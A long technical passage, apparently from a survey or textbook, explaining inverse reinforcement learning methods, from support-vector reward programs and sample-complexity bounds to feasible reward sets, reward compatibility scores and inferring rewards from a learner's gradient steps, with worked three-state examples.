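Suppose that in state 1 of the three-state world, each action moves the agent with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is, but the observer estimates this probability as 0.91 for the demonstrator's action and 0.89 for the alternative. With a small λ, Ng and Russell's first program now returns about (−1, 0.95, 1). In the estimated world, the demonstrator's action is more reliable, which makes up for the lower reward in state 2. In the true world, both actions are equally reliable, so an agent with this reward should go straight to state 3.

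If the errors go the other way, the program returns a reward that works. More data makes the errors smaller, but the program leaves a tie in state 1, so about half of all samples will still have an error that breaks the tie the wrong way.

### A program without ties

In 2019, Komanduru and Honorio proposed a program that rules out ties. Let d(i, a) again be entry i of (P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹ r, the margin over action a in state i up to a factor of γ. The program is to minimise ‖r‖₁ subject to

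d(i, a) ≥ 1 for every state i and every other action a.

This is a form of support vector machine, a method that separates points with a flat surface and keeps every point at a distance from it. Here the points are the difference rows, and the reward defines the surface. The required margin of 1 is arbitrary, since doubling the reward doubles every margin. The zero reward is no longer feasible, and the observer doesn't have to choose a λ or an R_max.

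In the original three-state world, the constraints are r(2) − r(3) ≥ 1 and 1.9 × r(3) − r(1) − 0.9 × r(2) ≥ 1. The solution is (−1.9, 1, 0), which has a norm of 2.9 and gives every state a margin of exactly 1. Shifting and rescaling it gives (0, 1, 0.655), the same reward we found earlier by maximising the smallest margin.

The program has a solution only if some reward makes the demonstrator's policy uniquely optimal. Komanduru and Honorio quantify this condition by calling a problem β-strictly separable, for a positive β, if some reward with an L1 norm of 1 makes every margin at least β. In the three-state world, dividing (−1.9, 1, 0) by its norm shows that β can be as large as 1/2.9, or about 0.345. A larger β allows more estimation error.

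Let ε be the largest error in any entry of the difference rows. Each error multiplies one entry of the reward, so each margin of a reward r is wrong by at most ε‖r‖₁.

1. Take the reward with norm 1 and true margins of at least β. Its estimated margins are at least β − ε, so dividing it by β − ε gives a reward that satisfies the estimated constraints and has norm 1/(β − ε).
2. The program's answer has the smallest norm of all such rewards, so its norm is at most 1/(β − ε).
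3. The estimated margins of this answer are at least 1, so its true margins are at least 1 − ε/(β − ε). This is not negative as long as ε is at most β/2.

Besides favouring sparse rewards, the L1 norm here limits the effect of the estimation errors. That is a better reason to use it than the hope that the true reward is sparse.

An observer usually doesn't know β, but step 3 also gives a way to check the program's answer. If ε times the answer's norm is at most 1, none of the answer's true margins can be negative. The observer can calculate the norm and work out a likely upper limit for ε from the amount of data.

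### 782 million samples for three states

To turn this into a number of samples, Komanduru and Honorio bound the error in the estimated transition probabilities and follow it through the matrix inverse. With n states and k actions, the program's answer makes the demonstrator's policy optimal with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

(64/(αβ²)) × (((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² × log(4nk/δ).

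Here α is the probability of reaching the least likely state one step after the start. For fixed γ and α, the number grows as n² × log(nk)/β².

No state in the three-state world leads to all three states, so we assume instead that each sample begins in a random state, which makes α one third. With γ = 0.9, β = 1/2.9 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 782 million samples.

This is far more than necessary. Every move in this world is deterministic, so one observation of each of the six state–action pairs is enough to estimate everything exactly. An observer who tries random actions in random states has a more than 95% chance of seeing all six pairs within 27 observations.

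The bound is so loose partly because the proof expands the matrix inverse as a sum of powers of P and assumes that the errors in all the powers add up in the worst possible way. An error of x in the transition probabilities can then become an error of 560x in a difference row. To keep that below β/2, the observer would have to know every transition probability to within about 0.0003. The proof then calculates how many samples this accuracy takes, using an inequality that has to cover every probability, from 0 and 1, which are the easiest to estimate, to those near one half, which are the hardest.

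The formula is more useful for showing what makes a problem hard. Halving β quadruples the number of samples needed. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 with β fixed multiplies that number by more than 11,000, because small errors in the transition probabilities build up over a long future.

Komanduru and Honorio compared their support vector program with Ng and Russell's program on randomly generated worlds with 5 states and 5 actions, 7 and 7, and 10 and 10. They estimated the transition probabilities from runs with random actions, gave both programs the same estimates, and counted how often the resulting reward satisfied all the true inequalities. With enough data, the support vector program succeeded in almost every trial, while Ng and Russell's succeeded much less often.

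We would expect that from the ties. But the test counts any violation as a failure, however small. In the example with unreliable actions, Ng and Russell's program keeps failing about half the time as the data grow, yet the demonstrator's loss under the recovered reward shrinks towards zero. The experiments also used γ = 0.1, so future rewards hardly mattered and errors had little chance to build up.

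### How few samples are too few

In 2021, Komanduru and Honorio asked how many samples any method needs. They constructed a family of worlds with two actions. In every world, the demonstrator's action leads to each state with equal probability, while the other action differs slightly from world to world. Each world has a reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal in that world and in no other world of the family.

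An observer who can always find a suitable reward can therefore tell the worlds apart. Information theory sets a minimum number of samples for doing this. The minimum grows with the logarithm of the number of worlds, and it is high because the worlds are so similar that each sample carries little information about which one it came from. With many states, an observer who has fewer than about n × log n samples picks the wrong world at least half the time. If β is smaller than the largest value the construction allows, this threshold is on the order of log n/(n²β²).

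The lower and upper bounds both grow as 1/β², but their dependence on the number of states n differs by a factor of n⁴. For seven states, that factor is 2,401, before counting the constants and the discount factor. The lower bound gives no information about very small worlds, because its formula is negative for three states.

Komanduru and Honorio also tested five methods, including their own program, Ng and Russell's, and Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, on worlds with 7 states and 7 actions. All five succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was near or below the lower bound, and improved only well above it. This fits the theorem, but it would also fit a much higher lower bound.

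### Estimating every reward that fits

The support vector program gives only one of the many rewards that explain the demonstrator's actions. In 2021, Alberto Metelli and three co-authors proposed estimating the whole feasible reward set instead, which leaves the choice of a reward for later.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data this takes. Their agent acts for a fixed number of steps H without discounting, and the reward, between −1 and 1, can depend on the state, the action and the step h. The feasible rewards are those of the form

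r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − (the expected value of V_{h+1} at the next state) − A_h(s, a).

V and A are the freely chosen values and nonnegative margins from the earlier discussion of rewards on actions. V is zero after the last step, and A is zero for the demonstrator's actions. The observer estimates the set by putting the estimated transition probabilities into the formula.

To compare two sets of rewards, Metelli and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance. They take the distance between two rewards to be the largest difference in any entry. The Hausdorff distance is then the largest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. It is large if some feasible reward is far from every reward in the estimated set, or if the estimated set includes a reward far from every feasible one.

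They prove that small errors in the transition probabilities lead to small distances between the sets. Suppose the demonstrator's action reaches state A with probability 0.501 and state B otherwise, while the alternative reaches each with probability 0.5. A reward of 1 in A and −1 in B explains the demonstrator's choice. If the observer estimates 0.499 instead of 0.501, the alternative looks better by 0.002. But reducing the immediate reward for the alternative by 0.002 makes the demonstrator's action optimal again, so the estimated set contains a reward very close to the original one.

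This doesn't work for state-only rewards, the kind Ng and Russell used. With an estimate of 0.499, a state-only reward fits only if B is at least as good as A. The nearest such reward to the original gives both states 0, at a distance of 1. This distance stays the same however close the two probabilities are to one half, so for any fixed number of samples there is a case where the estimated set is badly wrong. Metelli and colleagues find similar jumps if the reward must be the same at every step, or if the optimal action's value must exceed every alternative's by a minimum margin. With the margin requirement, the estimated set can be empty.

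Komanduru and Honorio avoid this problem by assuming that a β exists and letting the number of samples grow as β shrinks. Metelli and colleagues want one sample size that works for every world with the same numbers of states, actions and steps, so they have to allow any reward on actions. This makes the set of rewards easier to estimate but less informative, since it always includes rewards that only encode what the demonstrator did.

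### Matching bounds

Metelli and colleagues assume that the observer can try any action in any state at any step. Their algorithm samples every combination equally often until the error is small enough. With S states and A actions, the number of samples for an error of ε with probability 1 − δ is of the order of

(H³SA/ε²) × (S + log(1/δ)),

apart from logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³. For three states, two actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the full formula gives about 16 million.

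They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors. The proof combines two kinds of hard problem. In one, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one that is slightly more likely to reach the good state. The observer has to find that action among the A available, which accounts for the term with log(1/δ). In the other, an action makes some next states slightly more and others slightly less likely. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of states, which accounts for the additional S.

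The additional factor of S comes from estimating the whole feasible set. For one fixed value function, the observer only needs to estimate the average value of the next state for each action. But the feasible set contains a reward for every value function within the bounds, including one for which the errors in the estimated probabilities add up instead of cancelling. The observer therefore has to estimate every probability in the row well. The 2021 paper measured errors only against a chosen pair of rewards, and its bound doesn't contain this factor.

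An agent that will act on the recovered reward needs its loss under the true reward to be small. If the estimated and feasible sets are within ε of each other, every feasible reward has a counterpart in the estimated set whose optimal policies lose at most an amount proportional to Hε under that feasible reward. The observer still has to pick the right counterpart, and more data won't help with that choice.

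### Recordings that the observer cannot extend

Often the observer can't try any actions. A company may have years of driving data, for example, but can't test what happens when a car drives into oncoming traffic. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study an observer with two fixed datasets, one recorded from the demonstrator and one from another policy that may try more actions.

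If neither collection includes a certain action in a certain state, the observer can't learn where that action leads, even from infinitely many recordings of the same kind. The feasible reward set depends on where the action leads, so the observer can't learn that set either. Lazzati and colleagues replace it with two sets that the observer can learn. The inner set contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal in every world consistent with the recordings, and the outer set contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal in at least one such world. The true feasible set lies between them, and the observer can't get tighter bounds from the recordings.

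Suppose nobody ever takes the alternative action in state 3 of the original three-state world. With r(1) = 0 and r(2) = 1, we already know that r(3) can be anything from 0.474 to 1 if that action leads to state 1, as it really does, but must be 1 if it leads to state 2. The inner set therefore allows only r(3) = 1, while the outer set allows the whole range. The outer set happens to equal the true one here, but the observer can't know that.

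With a finite number of recordings, the transition probabilities that do appear are also uncertain. The algorithm PIRLO therefore considers every environment reasonably consistent with the data. It keeps a reward in the inner set only if the demonstrator's action is at least as good as the alternatives in the least favourable of these environments. It removes a reward from the outer set only if that action is worse than an alternative even in the most favourable one. The true set lies between the two estimates with high probability.

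Each set contains infinitely many rewards, so nobody can list either in full. Instead, PIRLO takes a proposed reward and classifies it as almost certainly feasible, almost certainly not feasible, or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using it to check the output of other methods, and tried it on highway driving data with rewards that people could interpret.

The number of recordings needed depends on how often important events appear in them. The demonstrator is deterministic, so the observer needs to see its action only once for each state it visits at each step. If it enters some state in 1% of runs, about 300 runs are enough to see that state with 95% probability. The observer uses recordings of the other policy to estimate probabilities, so the number needed grows as 1/ε², and it is larger if that policy seldom takes the demonstrator's actions.

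### When only the demonstrator is on record

The most common case, in which the observer has only recordings of the demonstrator, is also the least informative. Lazzati and colleagues prove a "bitter lesson" about this case, which is that every reward in the inner set gives the demonstrator's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in the same state.

An action nobody has tried might lead to the same state as the demonstrator's action. The two would then differ only in their immediate rewards, so the demonstrator's reward must be at least as high. This excludes any reward under which the demonstrator gives up something now for a larger gain later. If a student studies instead of going to a party, the observer can't be sure that the student would have enjoyed the party more, because the party might have been just as good for the student's grades. Inferring a reward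 this way is not much better than copying the actions.

Zhao, Wang and Bai had already studied fixed recordings in a 2023 preprint. Lazzati and colleagues say this method requires the demonstrator to be optimal in every state, including those it never enters. They also say it guarantees a nearly optimal demonstrator only if the policy behind the recordings is close enough to the demonstrator's. They object that an observer can always find at least one reward that fits, but their example, a reward that penalises every departure from the demonstrator's actions, is uninformative.

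### Too many states to check

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless for a car whose position and speed can take any value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a common remedy is to assume a linear MDP, in which the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. An agent can then learn to act well with an amount of data that depends on d rather than the number of states.

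Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that this assumption does not make the feasible set learnable. Their counterexample has S states, two actions and one step. The reward is θ for the first action in every state and 0 for the second, so the only unknown is θ, which lies between −1 and 1. If the demonstrator always takes the first action, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it takes the second action in even one state, both actions must be equally good there, so θ is 0.

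An observer who has checked 9,999 of 10,000 states still can't tell whether the feasible set is a range of rewards or a single reward, because the features describe the world and the reward but don't limit what the demonstrator might do in the last state. The difficulty disappears if the observer already knows the demonstrator's action in every state, but allowing the demonstrator a known range of suboptimality doesn't remove it.

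The unchecked state hardly matters in practice. If the agent is equally likely to start in any of the 10,000 states and θ is 1, it loses 0.0001 on average from one wrong action. The feasible set excludes a reward under which the demonstrator loses 0.0001, just as it excludes one under which the demonstrator loses everything.

### Grading rewards instead of accepting or rejecting them

Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the set with a score, which they call reward compatibility. For a reward r, the score is

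J*(r) − J_E(r),

where J* is the best possible expected return under r and J_E is the demonstrator's. It is the demonstrator's loss if r is the true reward, so a lower score means a better fit. The feasible set for a given start contains exactly the rewards with a score of zero.

If the demonstrator starts in state 1 of the three-state world, the reward (0, 1, 0.47) scores about 0.03 and (0, 0, 1) scores 0.9. Neither is feasible, but the first is just outside the range, while the second misrepresents the demonstrator's choice between the two routes. If the demonstrator's loss is known to lie between L and U, the score is instead the distance from its loss under r to that interval.

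The algorithm, CATY-IRL, has two phases. First it explores the world without any reward in mind, to gather enough data to plan well for whatever reward comes later. Then, for each proposed reward:

1. Add up the reward along each recording of the demonstrator and take the average, which estimates J_E.
2. Plan with the exploration data to estimate J*.
3. Subtract, and accept the reward if the result is below a chosen threshold.

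The observer doesn't need to know what the demonstrator does in every state, because an average over recordings is enough. A state too rare to appear in the recordings has little effect on the average.

The table gives the number of runs that are enough to estimate the score to within ε, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Recordings of the demonstrator | Exploration runs |
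|---|---|---|
| S states and A actions, any reward | H³SA × log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA × (S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| S states and A actions, a short list of N rewards | H² × log(N/δ)/ε² | H³SA × N × log(N/δ)/ε² |
| Linear MDP with d features, any linear reward | H³d × log(1/δ)/ε² | H⁵d × (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

The last row doesn't contain the number of states. The exploration rate in the first row has the same form as Metelli and colleagues' bound, and Lazzati and colleagues report that, apart from logarithmic factors, it can't be improved for an optimal demonstrator. In both problems, the observer has to know the world well enough to plan for any reward. The second row requires far fewer recordings, which helps a scientist who wants to compare a few hypotheses about an animal's goals.

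An error of ε in the score can put a reward on the wrong side of the threshold only if the reward's true score is within ε of the threshold. A user can raise the threshold by ε to avoid missing any acceptable reward, or lower it by ε to avoid accepting bad ones.

The score doesn't solve the problem of degeneracy, since constant rewards always score zero. The observer has to reject uninformative rewards by some other rule. Scores are also comparable only between rewards on the same scale, because dividing a reward by 100 divides its score by 100. For example, (0, 0, 0.01) describes the same wrong preferences as (0, 0, 1), but it scores 0.009 and looks better than (0, 1, 0.47). CATY-IRL only checks rewards, so someone has to propose them.

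If the observer can't explore, the score has the same problem as the feasible set, because the best possible return may depend on actions nobody has recorded. Lazzati and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest and highest scores consistent with the data. In the earlier example, where nobody has tried the alternative action in state 3, consider the reward (0, 1, 0.655). If that action leads to state 1, the demonstrator loses nothing. If it leads to state 2, the demonstrator loses about 1.32 by not alternating between states 2 and 3. More recordings of the demonstrator can't narrow this range.

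With a threshold above zero, the observer can accept some rewards that the "bitter lesson" excludes, under which the demonstrator passes up a better immediate reward. However, the result may then be wrong by as much as the threshold. The version of the algorithm for fixed recordings works only when the states are few enough to list, because its guarantee depends on the rarest state–action pair in the data. Lazzati and colleagues leave fixed recordings from very large worlds to future work.

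## Learning a reward from an agent's gradients instead of its optimal actions

The observers described so far watch agents with fixed policies, optimal or not. An agent that is still learning changes its policy a little at a time, and the direction of each change is evidence about its reward. Krishnamurthy and Yin consider an observer, the inverse learner, who sees only the successive policies of such an agent, the forward learner. The inverse learner doesn't know the transition probabilities and never sees a state or an action.

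### The forward learner's steps

A list of numbers θ, such as the probability of each action in each state, determines the forward learner's policy. R(θ) is the total reward which that policy earns on average. The forward learner can estimate the gradient of R, which lists how fast R(θ) rises as each number in θ increases, and it takes a small step in that direction:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k + ε g_k.

Here g_k is a noisy estimate of the gradient at θ_k, and ε is the step size. If R has several peaks, the learner may climb a low one, so it restarts from random points, or several learners start from different points. The inverse learner is given the probability density p₀ of the starting points.

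In the original three-state world, suppose the reward is (0, 1, 0.5) and the forward learner already takes the demonstrator's action in states 2 and 3. It starts in state 1 and is still learning what to do there, so θ is a single number, the probability of the demonstrator's action in state 1. States 2 and 3 have values of 5.5 and 5, which gives

R(θ) = 0.9 × (5.5θ + 5(1 − θ)) = 4.5 + 0.45θ.

The gradient is 0.45 everywhere. With ε = 0.01 and no noise, a learner at θ = 0.5 moves to 0.5045.

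The inverse learner subtracts each θ from the next, which gives εg_k. ε is unknown to the learner, so it divides by its own step size μ and gets βg_k, where β = ε/μ is an unknown positive number.

### Turning scattered slopes into a function

The inverse learner now has many noisy slopes of R, measured at points it didn't choose, and wants R itself. With one parameter, it could divide the line into short intervals, average the slopes in each and add them up. But the number of cells in such a grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Krishnamurthy and Yin instead let a point z wander through the space of parameters in such a way that it spends more time where R is high. One version of their algorithm moves it by

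z_{k+1} = z_k + μ K(θ_k − z_k) βg_k/(2p₀(z_k)) + √μ w_k.

The kernel K is a narrow bell-shaped function with a total area of 1. The inverse learner needs the slope at z_k but has the slope at θ_k. K gives that slope more weight the closer θ_k is to z_k, so a slope from far away hardly moves z.

Dividing by p₀ corrects for getting more slopes from places where learners often start. Without the division, z would still settle into a stable pattern, but the effects of R and p₀ on that pattern would be hard to separate.

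The last term is random noise, with each entry of w_k drawn from a standard normal distribution. Without it, z would climb to the nearest peak and stay there, and the inverse learner would learn the peak's location but nothing about the rest of R. This combination of gradient and noise is called Langevin dynamics, which physicists use to describe a particle in a liquid.

When μ is small and the kernel is narrow, the errors in the slopes average out over many steps. On average z drifts at the rate (β/2)R′(z), while the noise spreads it out. Imagine a large number of such points with density p(z). The drift carries a net flow of (β/2)R′(z)p(z) past z, and the noise carries a flow of −½p′(z), from crowded places to emptier ones. The density stops changing when the two cancel, which requires

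p′(z)/p(z) = βR′(z).

The left side is the slope of log p(z), so log p(z) equals βR(z) plus a constant, and p(z) is proportional to exp(βR(z)). The same holds with many parameters. The inverse learner records the values z takes, estimates the density from them, and takes its logarithm.

In the example with β = 1, if z turns back whenever it reaches 0 or 1, it visits points near 1 about 1.57 times as often as points near 0. The logarithm of 1.57 is 0.45, which is R(1) − R(0). The constant 4.5 can't be recovered, because the frequencies depend only on differences in R.

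The paper's main algorithm avoids dividing by p₀, which can be tiny. It multiplies both the slopes and the noise by p₀ and adds a term that compensates for the uneven noise. The resulting density is the same.

The argument assumes that the observed θ's are draws from p₀. This is reasonable if the runs are short and the steps small, but a learner that follows the gradient for a long time ends up far from where it started.

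Because μ stays constant, the inverse learner keeps responding to new gradients and can follow a reward that changes. Krishnamurthy and Yin analyse rewards that jump at random times. If the jumps are about as frequent as z's movements, z behaves like a particle in a landscape that keeps switching. The inverse learner needs enough time between jumps to collect the samples from which it can recover any one reward.

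### Three experiments

In the first experiment, the forward learners searched for the values of two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, that best fit a statistical model to some data. The model was an equal mixture of two bell curves, centred at θ₁ and θ₁ + θ₂. The true centres were 0 and 1, and since either could be θ₁, R had peaks at (0, 1) and (1, −1). Krishnamurthy and Yin ran 100,000 learners for 100 steps each and gave the inverse learner all ten million estimates.

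They compared the result with ordinary Langevin dynamics, which can use the gradient at its current location. For each parameter, they measured the distance between the two distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average distances over 100 runs were 0.0122 and 0.0202. These distances wouldn't reveal an error in how the two parameters' values are paired, since wrongly paired peaks at (0, −1) and (1, 1) would leave each parameter's own distribution unchanged. However, plots of the joint distributions also look very similar.

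In the second experiment, the forward learners trained a classifier with 124 parameters on a9a, a benchmark dataset of more than 32,000 records with yes-or-no labels. In so many dimensions, the observed points are almost never near z, so the basic algorithm would take far too long. Krishnamurthy and Yin therefore average 100 slopes before each move of z, giving more weight to those from points closer to z. This version also doesn't require p₀.

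It matched ordinary Langevin dynamics about as closely as a version that could request slopes near z. Ignoring the distance between θ and z gave very poor results. The method's success is a little puzzling. If the points follow a standard bell curve in each of the 124 dimensions, as the paper specifies, even the nearest of 100 is usually more than nine units from z, while the kernel's width is 0.1. The weighted average is then almost entirely the slope at one distant point, so nearby slopes can't fully explain the success.

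Only the third experiment uses an MDP, which has two states, two actions and a limit on the average of a second quantity, such as a fairness requirement in a wireless network. The forward learners maximise the average reward minus a large penalty for missing the limit. A random step could easily make a probability negative, so the inverse learner works with angles, writing the probabilities of the two actions as the squared sine and cosine of an angle. After 100,000 iterations, its samples lay along the same C-shaped ridge as the true penalised reward. The paper compares the two only by eye, and the ridge mostly reflects the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how accurately the method recovers differences in reward along the ridge.

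### How long the inverse learner must watch

Krishnamurthy and Yin prove that the samples have the right density in the limit, as the steps become infinitely small and the run infinitely long. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*, bound the error after k steps of a fixed size, which they write as ε and which corresponds to μ here. They measure it by the 2-Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move the samples, in root mean square, to give them the right density. Apart from constants, the distance is at most

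kμ√μ + exp(−kμ).

The first term is the error from taking steps of finite size, which builds up over the run. The second is the influence of the starting point, which fades as the run gets longer. Shrinking both terms therefore requires both a longer run and smaller steps. If all the constants were 1, getting each term down to 0.01 would take about a million steps, and 0.001 would take about 330 million. The real constants depend on the shape of R and can be much larger.

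A second theorem covers the last stage, in which the inverse learner estimates the density from its samples and takes the logarithm. With suitable settings, the recovered function is close to the true one with high probability.

The proofs require the forward learner's gradient estimates to stay above some minimum size on average and to keep a minimum amount of noise. Snow and Krishnamurthy meet the first condition by restarting the learner whenever its gradient becomes small. Their method therefore can't use an agent that has finished learning, which is the ideal demonstrator for Ng and Russell.

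They also assume that the slope of R is bounded and that it grows with distance from the centre over an unbounded space. No function satisfies both conditions, so the bound is more convincing as a guide to how the error scales than as a guarantee for a particular problem.

### Replacing the kernel

A narrow kernel discards nearly all the data, while a wide one mixes in gradients from places where R is different. *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy and Snow, 2026) avoids this tradeoff with a form of integration by parts for random paths.

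A simpler case shows the idea. Let X be a draw from a standard bell curve, and suppose we want the value of a function h at a point z. No draw ever lands exactly on z. But integration by parts gives

h(z) = A/B,

where A is the average of X h(X) − h′(X) and B is the average of X, with draws below z counting as zero in both. Every draw above z now contributes, however far away it is. The error falls as 1/√N with N draws, the usual rate for an average, while kernel estimates converge more slowly.

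For a forward learner, h is the derivative of the loss, and a weight computed from the learner's whole path replaces X. Since the formula contains h′, the inverse learner also needs the second derivative of the loss.

The method makes a strong assumption, that the inverse learner observes the first and second derivatives directly all along the path. It needs this because it also assumes that the forward learner adds random noise to its steps. When the steps are small, this noise is much larger than the gradient's contribution, so the inverse learner can no longer work out the gradient from successive positions.

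Krishnamurthy and Snow tested the method on the one-dimensional loss x⁴/4 + x²/2. Using 5,000 simulated paths to estimate each slope and 2,000 steps of z, they recovered the loss closely, up to a constant, with a slight bias and a few outliers. However, an observer who knows the exact slope at thousands of points on a line could recover the loss by interpolating between them and integrating. The method would be more useful with many parameters, where interpolation isn't practical, but the test doesn't cover this case.

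### The total reward of a policy and the reward of a state

Ng and Russell's inequalities constrain r, which has one number for each state. The Langevin methods recover R(θ), which has one number for each policy and already includes the effects of the transition probabilities, so the inverse learner doesn't need those probabilities. For the same reason, the methods also work for a classifier in training, which has no states or transitions.

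But R(θ) is of little help once the transitions change. In the three-state example, the rewards (0, 1, 0.5) and (4.5, 0.5, 0) both give R(θ) = 4.5 + 0.45θ, so knowing this function exactly isn't enough to tell them apart. Now suppose the demonstrator's action in state 1 leaves the agent there instead of taking it to state 2.

| Reward | New total at θ = 0 | New total at θ = 1 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
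| (0, 1, 0.5) | 4.5 | 0 | Leave for state 3 |
| (4.5, 0.5, 0) | 4.5 | 45 | Stay in state 1 |

An inverse learner that knew only the old R(θ) would choose θ = 1 in both cases. It could instead wait until the forward learner has adjusted to the new world and then estimate R again, which the constant step size makes possible. An observer who knows the reward of each state can plan for the new world without waiting.

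R(θ) still contains more information than a copied policy would, because it ranks every policy in the family, including those the forward learner tried and abandoned. But the ranking holds only for the environment the learner was training in.

### Equations instead of inequalities

An observer who knows the transitions can use gradients to find the reward of each state. For a fixed policy, the total reward is linear in the state rewards, and each state's coefficient is its discounted number of visits. Changing the policy parameters θ changes only these visits, so the gradient is also linear in the state rewards.

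In the example, raising θ shifts visits at the next step from state 3 to state 2, and the gradient is 0.9 × (r(2) − r(3)). A gradient of 0.45 therefore implies that r(2) − r(3) is exactly 0.5, whereas the optimal action in state 1 only implies that r(2) is at least r(3).

The relation holds whenever there are two actions and θ is the probability of the demonstrator's action in some state. The gradient is the discounted number of visits to that state times the margin there under the current policy. An observer can therefore learn the size of each margin from gradients, but only its sign from optimal actions.

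Suppose the learner also adjusts its probability of staying in state 3, and is already close to the demonstrator's policy everywhere. Starting from state 1, it makes about 8.1 discounted visits to state 3, so the second gradient is about 8.1 × 0.9 × (1.9 × r(3) − r(1) − 0.9 × r(2)). Under the true reward this gradient is about 0.36, so the expression in brackets is 0.05. With r(1) = 0 and r(2) = 1, the demonstrator's optimal actions allowed any r(3) from 0.474 to 1, but the two gradients give r(3) = 0.5.

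The gradients still can't reveal a constant added to every reward or, if rewards can depend on the action, potential shaping.

### When the gradient is zero

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, Pirotta and Restelli (2016) infer the reward of an expert who has finished learning. If expected reward varies smoothly with the policy's parameters, its gradient is zero at an optimal policy. They therefore look for the reward that makes the gradient at the expert's policy as close to zero as possible. The observer can estimate the gradient for each candidate reward from recordings of the expert, so the method needs neither the transition probabilities nor a new optimal policy for every candidate.

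The controller in Kalman's one-variable example, u = −kx, shows how this works. If the cost is w₁x² + w₂u² and the machine starts from x = 1, the total cost changes with k at the rate

(w₂k(k + 2) − w₁)/(2(1 + k)²).

If the expert uses k = 1, this is zero whenever w₁ = 3w₂, which agrees with Kalman's answer. The weights (3, 1), (6, 2) and (0, 0) all satisfy this condition. Pirotta and Restelli point out that the problem doesn't determine the scale and allows the zero reward, so they require the weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1. The answer is then (0.75, 0.25).

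With more features, the method collects the gradients of all the features in a matrix and solves for weights that give zero when multiplied by it. In a test on a five-dimensional controller with 1,000 recordings, this took less than two seconds, compared with four minutes to an hour for a general search. The weights are unique only if the policy has enough parameters to separate the features. If the gradients of the features nearly line up, even small estimation errors can make the weights meaningless.

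If no reward in the family makes the gradient exactly zero, the method returns the one that would change the expert's policy least. This partly allows for imperfect experts, but Pirotta and Restelli warn that the result is reliable only when the remaining gradient is small.

A zero gradient is less useful for the deterministic policies in Ng and Russell's theorem. At θ = 1 in the three-state example, the gradient is still 0.45, and the learner stops only because a probability can't exceed 1. If the policy uses softmax parameters instead, the gradient shrinks to zero as θ approaches 1 under every reward. The method suits policies whose parameters can move in both directions, such as the controller's k. Pirotta and Restelli add noise to deterministic experts for a related reason, since standard gradient estimates require some randomness in the policy.

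The gradient condition usually leaves several possible rewards even after the scale is fixed. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one that penalises departures from the expert's policy most heavily. This resembles Ng and Russell's preference for large margins, but it uses the curvature of the expected return at the expert's policy.

### Watching the steps of a learner

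Before the controller reaches the optimum, its steps contain more information. Suppose the true weights are (3, 1) and the observer knows that the step size is 0.1. The observer sees k move from 0.2 to 0.289 in one step, and later from 0.5 to 0.539. Dividing each change by 0.1 and putting it into the formula for the slope gives

w₁ − 0.44w₂ = 2.56

w₁ − 1.25w₂ = 1.75.

The only solution is (3, 1), with the right scale. An expert at the optimum reveals only the ratio.

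*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) generalises this to any number of steps and features. Its algorithm, LOGEL, finds the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between the predicted and observed steps. If the step sizes are known and the steps are varied enough to determine the weights, a direct formula gives them.

They give another reason to watch a learner. A driver practising on a new circuit gets into dangerous situations and corrects them, which shows what the driver wants to avoid. An expert may never get near those situations.

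If the observer has only recordings of the behaviour, LOGEL first fits a policy to the recordings from each stage, then alternates between estimating the step sizes and the reward weights. Ramponi and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the number of recordings grows. Watching more steps also helps, but their bound includes an error from the estimated gradients that extra steps can't remove. In their experiments, this error made no visible difference.

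One test used a grid with five regions whose reward weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. LOGEL recovered the weights, after normalisation, from four kinds of learner, including Q-learning, which doesn't follow the gradient of R(θ). It also found useful rewards for two simulated robots, although one robot's reward led to slower learning. The features for the hopping robot were the distance moved and the effort used, so the designers had already specified much of the reward.

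### Learners that follow a softmax rule

Jacq, Geist and colleagues had introduced the problem of inferring a reward from a learning agent a year earlier, in *Learning from a Learner* (2019), but they assumed that the agent learns in a different way. Their learner evaluates its current policy π₁ and then switches to a softmax policy π₂, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). Q is the action value under π₁, including a bonus for randomness, and the temperature τ sets how random π₂ is. In the three-state example with τ = 1, a learner that has been choosing at random in every state would raise its probability of taking the demonstrator's action in state 1 from 50% to 61%.

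Two successive policies are enough to find a reward that explains the change:

r(s, a) = τ log π₂(a|s) + τγ × (the expected divergence between π₁ and π₂ at the next state).

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The observer has to know the transition probabilities, γ and τ. The true reward can then differ from the formula's reward only by potential shaping, the same ambiguity that Cao and colleagues found for a softmax demonstrator that has finished learning. If π₁ and π₂ are equal, the second term vanishes and the formula reduces to one of the solutions for such a demonstrator.

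Jacq and colleagues say that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state and the world is deterministic. The earlier example of alternating day and night shows that the states must also be suitably linked.

On a small grid with exact knowledge of both policies, an agent trained on the recovered reward reached the best possible score, 5.68. The observed learner had only improved from −19.7 to 0.72. Results were more mixed with limited recordings and other kinds of learners.

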